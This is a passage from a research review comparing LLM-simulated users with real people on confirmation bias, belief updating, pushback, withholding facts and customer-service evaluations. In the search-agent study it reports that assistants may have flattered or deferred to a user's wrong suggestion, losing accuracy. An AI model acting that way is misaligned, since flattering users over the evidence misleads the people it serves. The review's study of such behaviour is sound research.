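Set-ups with a higher ratio generally solved more games, and Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias hinders models. But step-by-step reasoning helped all three Qwen models solve more games even though it made their tests more confirming. So the ratio can't measure only poor reasoning, which is what Klayman and Ha's argument would predict. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that argument and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, but some aren't. If the hidden rule is "all numbers end with 1" and the model guesses "negative numbers in descending order", the set −5, −10, −20 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so the result shows that the guess is wrong.

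Two prompts that psychologists developed for people helped some models. One told the model to think of a feature of the last example and test its opposite. The other asked it to find two rules, one for sets labelled DAX (those that fit) and one for sets labelled MED (those that don't). On average, the prompts raised the share of games solved from 42% to 56% in the set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. In the set-ups without it, the opposites prompt raised the share from 19% to 25%, while the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%.

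The two-rule version also greatly improved people's success in an earlier study by Tweney and colleagues, so reasoning models respond to it in the same direction as people do. The effects on testing appear opposite, perhaps only because the studies count tests differently. According to Klayman and Ha, people made even fewer negative tests in this version, while the models' ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests rose in nine of the 11 set-ups. If someone proposes a set because they expect it to be MED, it is a positive test of their MED rule, but Jhaveri and colleagues would count it as a disconfirming test of the DAX rule.

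### What the rule-discovery results can show about simulators

The models' ratios are only loosely comparable with those of Wason's participants, although most fall between the 0.24 of people who first announced a wrong rule and the 1.79 of those who were right first time. Wason's figures come from 29 people and a single rule, while the models faced 16 rules, some of them narrow. Wason's participants chose when to announce a rule and learned whether they were right, whereas the models had to guess in every round, got no feedback on their guesses, and had 45 chances to be right. For the same reasons, the 73% of games Gemini 2.5 Pro solved is not closely comparable to the 21 of 29 people who found Wason's rule, even though the percentages are almost the same.

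The experiment with the chatbot and the experiment with the models have even less in common. The people in the chatbot experiment judged examples that someone else had picked, while the models picked their own, so Batista and Griffiths's data contain no balance of tests to compare with the models'. Both experiments measured discovery, but Batista and Griffiths also measured confidence, which Jhaveri and colleagues did not report. Both experiments suggest that a learner does better after meeting cases that contradict the current guess, but they can't show whether models are more or less biased than people.

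The models also did the task without simulating users, so their ratios measure the models' own bias rather than the bias they would show as simulated users. A direct test would give people and simulated users the same starting numbers, let both propose their own sets, and ask both to rate their confidence after each answer.

### Weighing evidence that someone else supplies

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) directly compares how people and models weigh evidence. In the study, 391 people in the UK gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again. Six models simulated each person from a prompt that included the person's initial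 view, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores, and the same three comments.

For five of the six models, the average final view was close to people's, but the individual changes behind it were different. People more often kept exactly their starting view, and those who changed it tended to move further. The models made many small changes and drifted towards neutral. Pohl and colleagues cite a similar result from Rieger and Roesler's study of advice-taking, in which models adjusted their estimates far more readily than people did. Keeping one's view after reading three Reddit comments isn't necessarily a bias, since the comments may be weak evidence.

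The models also responded to wording that made little difference to people. Half the participants saw each topic as a statement in favour and half as a statement against. On basic income, people's support fell by 0.43 points with one wording and 0.36 with the other. Among the people simulated by Gemini 3 Flash, support fell by 0.54 points when the statement was in favour and by only 0.05 when it was against.

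Participants also ranked the comments by how convincing they were, and no model's rankings correlated with theirs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people disagreed so much that there was little consensus to predict. It is more telling that each model tended to prefer the same comments whichever persona it was playing, since people with different views and backgrounds found different arguments convincing.

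The results depended on giving the model the person's real starting view. When the models had to infer it from demographics and personality, they produced too few people with strong views, and the simulated people's final views were also systematically wrong. Removing demographics and personality from the prompt but keeping the starting view had no consistent effect. In an alignment evaluation about a user attached to a belief, the persona needs to include the belief and how strongly the user holds it.

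Evidence on motivated reasoning, in which people process information so as to reach the conclusion they want, is less direct. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political studies, which originally had 8,558 participants, on 10 mostly small models. In the original studies, prompts to be even-handed or cues about what each party supported changed people's opinions. Only three of the 22 correlations between human and model opinions were positive and statistically significant. Another 18 could not be calculated because the models gave too few usable answers. But the main tests gave the models no personas, and so no party loyalty, which makes the results better evidence of the models' own opinions than of how well they could play a partisan.

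Research on search agents (models that look up documents before answering) shows why it matters to separate choosing evidence from weighing it. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents factual questions about fictional people and events. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The suggestion cut GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points, mainly because its searches stopped finding documents that supported the right answer. Qwen3-Next usually still found those documents but opened them less often. MiniMax M2.5 often opened them but still gave the wrong answer. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

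These agents were playing assistants, not users, and Xiao and Yu point out that the agents may have been trusting or flattering the user instead of showing confirmation bias. Still, a fix that works at one stage can fail at another. Telling MiniMax to look for evidence against the leading answer made it open the opposing documents more often but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points.

### Defending a view in real conversations

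Huang's WildChat study is the best evidence on how simulated users defend a view, because it compares their replies with what real users wrote at the same point in the same conversation. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while the simulator built on GPT-6 Luna did so after 27.1% of each.

Huang used conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. The simulator received each conversation up to and including the assistant's challenge or endorsement, and either wrote the user's next message or gave no reply. A judge model labelled the real and simulated messages without being told which were real. A message counted as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the original position.

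The main measure is the stance gap, D. For real users and for the simulator, one first subtracts the pushback rate after endorsements from the rate after challenges:

Δ = P(pushback after a challenge) − P(pushback after an endorsement).

The stance gap is the difference between the two results:

D = Δ_simulator − Δ_real.

A simulator whose pushback rate is 10 points too high in both situations has a stance gap of 0, because the excess cancels out. The stance gap therefore measures sensitivity to the situation separately from the overall level of pushback. Δ is about 0.12 for real users and 0 for Luna, so D is −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to −0.08).

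Luna also resisted some challenges by claiming that the assistant had misunderstood the request, with phrases such as "I meant". It did this after 21.2% of challenges, compared with 5.7% for real users. Huang did not count such messages as pushback. In a sample of 40, about half insisted on the original request in other words, and about half reinterpreted it, often by inventing something the user had never mentioned. Counting between 30% and 50% of all these messages as pushback shrinks the stance gap to between −0.08 and −0.05, and counting all of them removes it.

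Luna's pushback depended much more on whether a judge model rated the assistant's position as correct, and this was even clearer after endorsements than after challenges.

| What the assistant did | Pushback from real users | Pushback from Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position and was right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
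| Endorsed the user's position and was wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users mostly reacted to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna mostly reacted to whether the assistant was right. Luna pushed back most often when the assistant agreed with a mistaken user.

In one such case, the user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because the fall takes forever and the black hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross. The real user then repeated the argument, whereas Luna, playing that user, objected that it fails because the infinite time is only an artefact of the coordinate system. In 20 sampled conversations where the assistant had endorsed a mistaken position, Luna corrected the user's own claim in 10, while none of the real users corrected theirs.

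This resembles the drift towards neutral that Pohl and colleagues found, although one kind of simulated user looks too argumentative and the other too easily moved. In both cases, the model may be expressing its own default view of the question instead of the view of the person it is simulating.

### Other simulators and two attempted fixes

Not all models have this problem. Huang tested GPT-6.1 Sol on almost all the conversations and three Claude models on about 200 of them. In these samples, real users pushed back about 20% to 21% of the time after challenges and 8% to 9% of the time after endorsements.

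| Simulator | Pushback after challenges | Pushback after endorsements | Stance gap D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +0.05 |

Sol, Opus and Sonnet were all more sensitive to disagreement than Luna, but they also pushed back far more often than people. Haiku's pushback rate was closest to the human rate, though its sample was too small to tell whether its sensitivity to disagreement was closer to Luna's or to real users'. Sol, Opus and Sonnet also still reacted to whether a challenge was correct. Sol, for example, pushed back after 26% of the challenges that the judge rated correct and 62% of those it rated incorrect.

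Huang tried two ways of fixing Luna. One was to add real users' replies from three similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. This lowered Luna's overall pushback to about 24%, closer to the human level, but Luna still pushed back almost equally often after challenges and endorsements. Replies from three random conversations worked just as well. The examples seem to have taught Luna how users write, but not when they object.

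The other fix was an instruction for Luna to use only the knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed. With this instruction, Luna's stance gap (Δ) over 360 conversations was 0.12, which nearly matched the 0.10 for real users. But the effect of correctness on Luna's pushback fell only from 0.41 to 0.31, while Huang's target was to halve it. Almost all the improvement came from cases where the assistant endorsed a mistaken position, in which pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3%. After mistaken challenges, pushback barely changed (53.7% to 52.0%).

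The prompt therefore made Luna less likely to correct its own character but no less likely to correct the assistant. It also explicitly told Luna to pay attention to agreement, so the improvement may just be Luna following that instruction. The share of times Luna declined to reply also rose from 3.5% to 13.1%.

Huang compares Luna's behaviour to the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when imagining someone who doesn't know it. If this were the full explanation, the second fix, which was meant to limit Luna's knowledge, should also have reduced its objections to mistaken challenges, but it didn't. However, prompts may be unable to limit what a model knows, in which case the test can't show whether the explanation is right.

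### How far the WildChat results can be trusted

The assistant's stance was not randomly assigned. The challenges and endorsements come from different searches and differ in topic, date and position in the conversation, any of which might affect pushback. Within the largest batch from a single search, the stance gap was smaller, at −0.08. The 20.5% pushback rate applies only to clear, explicit challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, real users pushed back only 8% to 10% of the time, so a simulator tuned to 20.5% would probably push back too often in ordinary conversations.

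The main comparison leaves out users who never replied. Real users left slightly more often after a challenge, and some may have been too annoyed to argue. Counting silence as no pushback in a random subset of 300 conversations gives a stance gap of −0.17, so the conclusion doesn't depend on leaving these users out. However, the messages can't show what the people who left were thinking.

The larger uncertainty comes from the judge models, which did not all find a stance gap. The main judge found only about 45% of the disagreements that people had labelled in a public dataset. It also missed some short messages in which real users just repeated their request, which would make real users look less persistent than they were.

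The evidence that Luna checks facts when it should be defending a belief is fairly strong, but the evidence that real users don't care whether the assistant is right is much weaker. When Claude Opus 5.5 rated 144 of the challenges, Luna still pushed back about twice as often when the assistant was wrong as when it was right (49.5% against 25.4%), but so did real users (26.6% against 13.8%). Huang proposes an experiment that would settle the question by randomly assigning real people and simulated users an assistant that agrees or disagrees with them, rightly or wrongly.

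## Selective reporting: what users leave out

A fact the user leaves out is harder for an assistant to deal with than a belief the user argues for, because often nothing in the conversation shows that the fact is missing. The user may withhold it out of shame or self-interest, think it is irrelevant, or not know or remember it. A simulator needs to match these causes as well as the number of omissions.

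### What people keep from their doctors

The best human data on deliberate withholding come from medicine. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked 4,510 US adults whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. The respondents came from two samples, one of online workers with an average age of 36 and one of people aged 50 and over.

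| What they avoided telling a clinician | Online workers | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| That they disagreed with a recommendation | 45.7% | 31.4% |
| That they did not understand instructions | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| That they had an unhealthy diet | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| That they did not take a prescription as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| That they did not exercise | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| That they took a certain medication | 15.5% | 10.4% |
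| That they took someone else's prescription medication | 13.9% | 8.8% |
| At least one of these | 81.1% | 61.4% |

Shame was the most common motive, with people giving fear of being judged or lectured as a reason for 81.8% of omissions in the first sample and 64.1% in the second. In both samples, people also gave two self-interested reasons, each for about a third of omissions: they didn't want the information in their medical record, or they didn't want to have to make a difficult change. They said "I didn't think it mattered" for 38.6% of omissions in the first sample and 32.9% in the second. People could tick several reasons, and the percentages add up to far more than 100%, so one omission often had several reasons.

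Users most often left out their disagreement. Some real users in Huang's study who didn't push back against the assistant may also have disagreed without saying so.

These figures can't be used directly to set how often a simulated user should withhold something, because they count people who had ever done so, not how often they did it. The reasons are also people's own explanations after the fact, and people may be less embarrassed with a chatbot than with a doctor, or more worried about where their answers will end up. The surveys are more useful for deciding which personas should withhold more. In both samples, women, younger people and people in poorer health were more likely to have withheld something. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* also found more withholding among women and younger people. Education made no significant difference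 in the two samples, so they don't support making less educated personas more secretive.

There is less evidence about people withholding facts out of self-interest in disputes. *RPS* (2026), which develops ways to get information from users, plausibly assumes that legal clients may conceal unfavourable facts but tend to answer truthfully when asked directly and precisely. The medical figures may be a poor guide to how often people in disputes withhold facts, because patients who hide their diet mostly harm themselves, whereas someone in a legal dispute may gain from hiding a fact.

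### What seems irrelevant, and what people don't know

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) measured omission in a setting where nobody had much reason to hide anything. Eight law students and eight students without legal training each read 50 real Chinese civil cases, for two minutes each. They then put the material away and wrote to a legal assistant as the plaintiff, describing the case in detail. Legal experts had marked two facts in each case that decided the outcome.

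| Decisive facts included | Students without legal training | Law students |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 224 | 317 |
| One | 97 | 59 |
| Neither | 79 | 24 |
| Share of all decisive facts | 68.1% | 86.6% |

Both groups wrote messages of similar length, so the students without legal training mostly included other facts instead. Some of the omissions must be due to forgetting. If law students nearly always recognised a decisive fact, they had probably forgotten most of the 13.4% they left out. The other students' omission rate was 18.5 points higher, and they would then have left out most of these additional facts because they misjudged their relevance, although legal training probably also makes the facts easier to remember.

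The omissions also tend to occur together. If the students without legal training had left out each fact independently 31.9% of the time, about 41 of their 400 messages would have contained neither fact. The actual number was 79. A simulator that dropped each fact at random at the human rate would match the average omission rate but produce only about half as many messages that leave out both facts.

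None of these studies measures how often users don't know a fact. Levy and colleagues asked only about things people had avoided saying, and the students had read all the facts beforehand. But some cases in *LexPilot* illustrate the problem. In one, a tourist with dysentery wants compensation from a travel agency, and the case depends on whether the agency's meals caused the illness. The tourist may have no way of knowing this, in which case further questions wouldn't help.

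Assistants handled these gaps badly. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the students' incomplete messages, only 7.3% of its answers included a statement that more information was needed, and 41.3% included an outright prediction of the verdict.

### A medical study with real and simulated patients

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments on what people tell a chatbot. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they normally would at home. Participants read one of ten medical scenarios written as if it were happening to them, such as "You have a persistent headache". They chose one of five responses, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. One group of doctors had agreed on the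 right response beforehand, and another had listed the relevant conditions. Each group of participants produced 600 answers.

When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and chose the right response in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

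Omission explains only part of this failure. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the scenario, but only 65.7% of the time when talking to a participant. Incomplete information is probably a major cause of that 29-point drop, although the models also misread some messages. The rest of the loss, at least another 31 points, occurred because participants' answers often didn't include a relevant condition that GPT-4o had mentioned.

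Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what participants had left out. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16 conversations, either unprompted or because the model asked.

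These participants had little reason to feel ashamed, because the symptoms belonged to a fictional patient, and they had all the facts in writing. They probably left details out because they misjudged what was relevant or made too little effort. The scenarios included irrelevant details by design, so participants had to decide what mattered. Some asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little information. One participant seems to have withheld information on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it later.

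The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. In the prompt, they told GPT-4o that the patient had no medical knowledge, and instructed it to use everyday language and short messages and not to invent symptoms. They didn't tell it to leave anything out.

| | Real participants | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | 60.7% |
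| Chose the right response | under 44.2% | 57.3% |

The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario had no relationship to real participants' success. Their success at choosing a response was weakly related to real participants' success, with slopes of 0.20 to 0.33, where 1 would mean that the human score rose one point for each point in the simulated score. Simulated scores that are nearly all 0% or 100% would flatten that slope even if the simulator ranked the scenarios correctly, so the result for conditions is clearer evidence of failure.

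Bean and colleagues compared the final scores of simulated patients and human participants, not the facts each group mentioned, so the study doesn't show that simulated patients do better because they tell the assistant more. A simulated patient could also score higher because it interprets the assistant's reply better, or because GPT-4o can produce the answer without the assistant's help. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right response 64.7% of the time.

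### How simulators leave things out

Other research suggests that simulated users say too much by default. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing as one of the two most common problems with simulated patients, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated customers volunteer all the relevant information at the start. In *The Average Patient* (2026), simulated patients across 17 models reported nearly every symptom at a middling level on most psychiatric questionnaires, which would leave a clinician almost no absent symptoms to discover. Their answers also varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total score. Giving the simulator a real person's symptom profile restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews.

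Designers have tried several ways to keep simulated users from volunteering too much. The simplest, used in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, is a rule that releases a hidden fact only in reply to a matching question. This makes the test repeatable, but the rule doesn't model why a user would withhold a fact, so it treats embarrassing and dull facts the same way.

*Think Like a Doctor* (2026) comes closer to the human causes of omission. Its distrustful simulated patients hesitate to share information, those with poor recall are unsure of their medical history, and confused ones give inconsistent answers. All of them describe their current symptoms vaguely, and articulate ones may offer a self-diagnosis instead of details. Clinicians found these patients more realistic than those in the simulator the paper builds on. However, the clinicians judged how the conversations read, so their ratings don't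 measure whether the simulated patients omit the same facts, at the same rate, as real patients do.

Some evaluations penalise omission. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) counts it as an error when a simulated patient omits something important from its script. In its example, the patient's mother had a heart attack at 56, but the patient denies any family heart problems when the doctor asks. Such an answer would usually be a serious mistake in a simulator, but real patients sometimes give one, and a simulator tuned to score perfectly on this measure never would.

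### Why a defensive style is different from an omission

The simulated users in *BayesBench* describe a conflict piece by piece, giving the same facts in different styles. The conflicts come from 100 posts on a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. A neutral user states the facts plainly, a conceding user adds self-blame, and a defending user adds grievance and justification.

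Suppose a man lends his sister his car and promises to cover any damage. She returns it with a dented door and refuses to pay $600 for the repair. He asks an assistant to help him write a firm letter, but doesn't mention his promise.

| Version | What he writes about the promise | Does the assistant know about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "I told her I would cover any damage." | Yes |
| Conceding | "I did say I'd cover any damage, so maybe I'm being unfair." | Yes |
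| Defending | "I did say I'd cover any damage, but nobody means a whole door." | Yes |
| Omitting | Nothing | No |

A careful assistant can ignore the tone of the first three versions and give the same advice. The fourth leaves out whether they had agreed on anything, so even an assistant that reads every word carefully can get the case wrong unless it asks or makes its advice depend on the answer. A test that varies only style can't show whether an assistant does this.

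How suspicious the assistant should be depends on how often real users leave out facts like this. Suppose 40 of every 100 users with such a complaint have made a promise like this, and half of those don't mention it. Then 80 users don't mention a promise, and 20 of them, or 25%, made one. If simulated users always mention their promises, then those who don't mention one haven't made one. An assistant that never asked would do well with these simulated users but would be wrong about a quarter of the real users who don't mention a promise.

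*BayesBench* therefore provides evidence about style. Across seven fairly old open-weight models, whether users were defending, neutral or conceding made no clear difference to the final verdict, but it changed the assistants' replies. Assistants pushed back on justified self-blame in 6% to 20% of turns with conceding users, and in 5% or fewer with the others. A judge model rated 72% of the supportive behaviours it examined with defending users as unwarranted by the evidence so far, 60% with neutral users and 56% with conceding users.

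When the writer was at fault, the most damaging facts tended to come late in the story, and the larger models favoured the writer most strongly in the early turns. A user who left after three messages would in effect have omitted the later facts.

Two features of the design make it hard to distinguish style from omission. The "full" account contains only what the writer chose to post, so it already had unknown omissions before the simulator began. The benchmark also includes medical cases with a patient who downplays symptoms. A patient who calls severe chest pain "a bit of discomfort" mentions the pain but may leave out its severity.

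### Simulated users who are supposed not to know

A model playing someone who lacks a fact may still use that fact. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) calls this knowledge leakage. The researchers asked personas to rate obscure real items, such as the fibre supplement psyllium husk, and invented items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". The prompt said that the persona had never heard of the item. If the model were setting its knowledge aside, it should rate the real item and its invented counterpart about the same.

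When asked, the personas kept to the prompt and never claimed to know a real item, in 96 questions to each of two models. But across five GPT and Gemini models, the personas rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than those items' twins on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41), and all five models showed the effect.

For items with a bad record, the average difference between the real items and their twins was close to zero because two opposite effects cancelled out. On questions about the hazard itself, such as the safety of a household chemical or food additive, the real items scored 0.36 points lower than their twins. On questions about a company or civic organisation, the real items scored 0.44 points higher, perhaps because they sounded familiar. The researchers noticed this split only after seeing the average, so it needs confirming.

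The leak is small, about a twentieth of the scale. By comparison, expert personas, which were allowed to use their knowledge, rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones. It is also unclear how much of the small gap comes from knowledge. "Psyllium husk" may sound more like a product than "Psyllyer humb", and Lee and colleagues had no human participants to show whether people who had heard of neither would also prefer "Psyllium husk".

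Even so, the study shows that asking a persona what it knows is a poor way to check a simulator. In a medical conversation, a model that recognises the illness might mention exactly the symptoms a doctor would want to hear about, even if it otherwise plays someone with no medical knowledge. The same problem may be more visible when simulated users correct the beliefs they are supposed to hold.

### What happens when the assistant asks

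Of the studies here, Zhang and colleagues' most carefully checked whether a simulator releases facts at the right moment. Their simulated client, played by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had the key facts of a case and answered an assistant's questions. For 72 cases, legal experts wrote three kinds of question about a missing fact. They asked for it explicitly in direct questions, used everyday language or a piece of evidence to ask for it in indirect ones, and only mentioned the legal concept in broad ones. In a fourth test, the researchers repeated the direct question after withholding the fact from the simulator.

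| Question | Appropriate answer | Revealed too much | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 94.4% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Indirect | 91.7% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Broad | – | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Direct, with the fact withheld from the simulator | 93.1% (said it didn't know) | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The simulator follows its instructions very well and rarely invents an answer when it has none. But the instructions describe the researchers' idea of a cooperative client, and no real clients answered the same questions. The simulator could be more secretive than real clients when asked a broad question, because its prompt tells it not to volunteer hidden facts, whereas a real client asked about "the contract" might well tell the whole story. It could also be more open when asked a direct question, which a real client with something to hide might evade.

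These differences affect the benchmark results. The researchers scored each assistant's predictions by their agreement with the real verdicts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 on the incomplete consultation, 0.518 after questioning the cooperative client, and 0.646 when it had the complete story from the start. It scored 0.478 with a client that answered the first relevant question vaguely and gave details only after a follow-up, losing almost half the benefit of asking questions. GPT-5.6 Sol lost more than 60% of that benefit.

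### Predicting what people will share

If models could predict what a particular person is willing to reveal, designers could build that willingness into the persona. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested this using data from 1,000 people in five published studies of privacy and AI. These people had answered questions such as how often they share personal identifiers with a chatbot. Nine models tried to predict each person's answers from their demographics, experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy.

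The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing on a five-point scale. The models kept most of their advantage over guessing without any information about the person. They averaged about 35%, and adding the person's experience and attitudes raised this by only 3.3 points. Larger models and more reasoning barely helped. Accuracy was lowest for questions about medical consultations with a language model, and for people who used AI a lot. The researchers suspect that models treat experience with AI as a sign of willingness to share.

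People's attitudes to privacy often predicted their answers less well than their experience with AI did. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the privacy paradox, the gap between how concerned people say they are about privacy and what they disclose. But the models were also mostly predicting what people said in questionnaires, so the gap here is between general attitudes and specific answers. People's actual behaviour in a conversation might be even harder to predict.

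The scoring is strict because a near miss on a five-point scale counts as wrong, and people might not give the same answers themselves on another day. Still, the low accuracy is a good reason not to trust a persona described as "concerned about privacy" to withhold what a real concerned user would. The study also covers types of information, such as names and health records, rather than whether someone will mention a broken promise during a quarrel.

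### The missing comparison

None of these studies gives people and simulated users the same facts and counts what each leaves out. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with human actors playing patients, but it measures style and content rather than omissions. Zhou and colleagues come closest. They measure how much of the key information in a conversation comes from the user rather than the assistant, and compare real users with simulated ones. This can reveal a simulated user who supplies too much, but it counts only information that came up, so it misses facts the user knew and never mentioned.

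A first comparison would be fairly cheap, because the conversations from the medical study already exist as a dataset. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) describes it as 1,800 dialogues covering ten scenarios. Researchers could list the facts in each scenario, mark which ones each participant mentioned, and do the same for simulated patients given the same scenarios. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) provides a suitable measure, which it calls intent coverage:

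coverage = facts mentioned at least once / facts given to the user.

This would show whether simulated patients match the level and spread of omission when nobody has a motive to hide anything.

Testing self-interest needs a new experiment. People and simulated users would read the same account of a dispute, with five facts that help their side and five that hurt it, and then ask an assistant for advice. Half the people would earn a bonus if the assistant took their side, and the other half if its advice matched an expert's. Simulated users would have the same goals in their prompts. The assistant would ask nothing at first, then a broad question, then a direct one. The main result would be

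selectivity = coverage of helpful facts − coverage of damaging facts.

Someone who mentions four helpful facts and one damaging one has a coverage of 0.5 and a selectivity of 0.6. A simulated user who mentions five facts at random also has a coverage of 0.5, but a selectivity of about 0. Comparing the two bonus groups would show how much a motive changes what people say, and whether simulated users change as much.

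To separate the causes, the researchers would take the account away before the conversation and ask people afterwards which facts they remembered and which they thought mattered. If someone remembered a damaging fact, thought it mattered and never mentioned it, they probably withheld it. This method can't be used with simulated users, because the account stays in their prompt and their reports of what they know are unreliable. Instead, the researchers would have to compare simulated users' answers to the broad and direct questions with the answers of people whose reasons for leaving facts out are known.

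Shame is the hardest cause of omission to test, because an invented account gives people little to be ashamed of. A study could instead have people answer a confidential questionnaire about their own diet, drinking and medication, then ask an assistant for health advice some days later. Simulated users would receive the same questionnaire answers. However, the people most ashamed of a habit may also leave it out of the questionnaire, and this weakness is hard to remove.

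## Chatbot evaluations repeated with real people

The most direct test of a simulator is to run an evaluation twice, once with people and once with simulated users, and see whether the assistant gets the same score. Several studies published in 2026 did this or something close to it. They mostly measured users' manner, such as politeness and message length, and their cooperation, such as how readily they gave information and how firmly they refused an offer. These aren't cognitive biases, and a simulator could get all of them wrong and still show the same anchoring bias as people. Only *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also measured biases of judgment, and no study in this group tested anchoring or confirmation bias.

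### Customer service with 451 people

τ-bench tests AI customer-service assistants for an airline and a shop. A simulated customer has a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The assistant can look up and change orders or bookings, but it has to follow company policy. At the end, an automatic check compares the company's database with the correct result.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* replaced the simulated customers with 451 people in the United States, who played the same customers in the same 165 tasks. Three groups each covered every task once, so the study could also measure how much groups of people differ from one another. It then had 31 language models play the customers. The assistant was GPT-5.2 throughout.

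With people, the assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with four models trained specifically to simulate users or write like people than it did with people. The study attributes this to the four models' difficulty in following complex instructions, since their behaviour was mostly not very human-like. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a simulator is realistic.

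Simulated customers made the assistant's job easier by saying what they wanted clearly and early. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also more polite, with a polite phrase in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for details with only a name and postcode and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and needed three turns.

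The study also reports that simulators lack realistic frustration, but the evidence for this is weaker. It includes examples of people complaining bluntly where a simulator apologised and suggested something else. But on the same 50 tasks, people and GPT-5-mini each used emotional words in only 1.3% of messages. The word counts cover all messages, not just those that follow a mistake by the assistant, so they can't show how people or the simulator react to mistakes.

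The real gap in cooperation may be larger than these figures. The study used a language model to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the person had followed the instructions with reasonable effort. This removes careless participants, but probably also some of the confused and half-hearted behaviour that real customers show.

The participants were also playing a role, and people with problems of their own might behave differently. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, avoided this by starting from 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 subject areas, from mental health to job applications. They had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six prompt-only simulators averaged 309 to 2,102. The simulated users also disclosed more about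 themselves and gave far more positive feedback. Simulators are therefore more cooperative than people outside customer service too, even when the people are not role-playing.

### The User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* combines its comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index (USI):

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)) / 6.

D1 to D4 measure how closely the simulator matches people in communication style, in how it gives information, in how it asks for and expresses clarity, and in how it reacts when things go wrong. Each is an average over several features, such as the share of polite messages. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

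100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For politeness, GPT-4o's 49.0% and people's 15.3% give 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48.

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the study sorts the tasks into five levels of difficulty, finds the gap between the assistant's success rates with people and with the simulator at each level, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the simulator's and people's ratings of the assistant, as a share of the rating scale.

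| Customer | USI | Communication style (D1) | Gap in assistant's success (ECE, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 87.4 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 51.6 | 11.1 |
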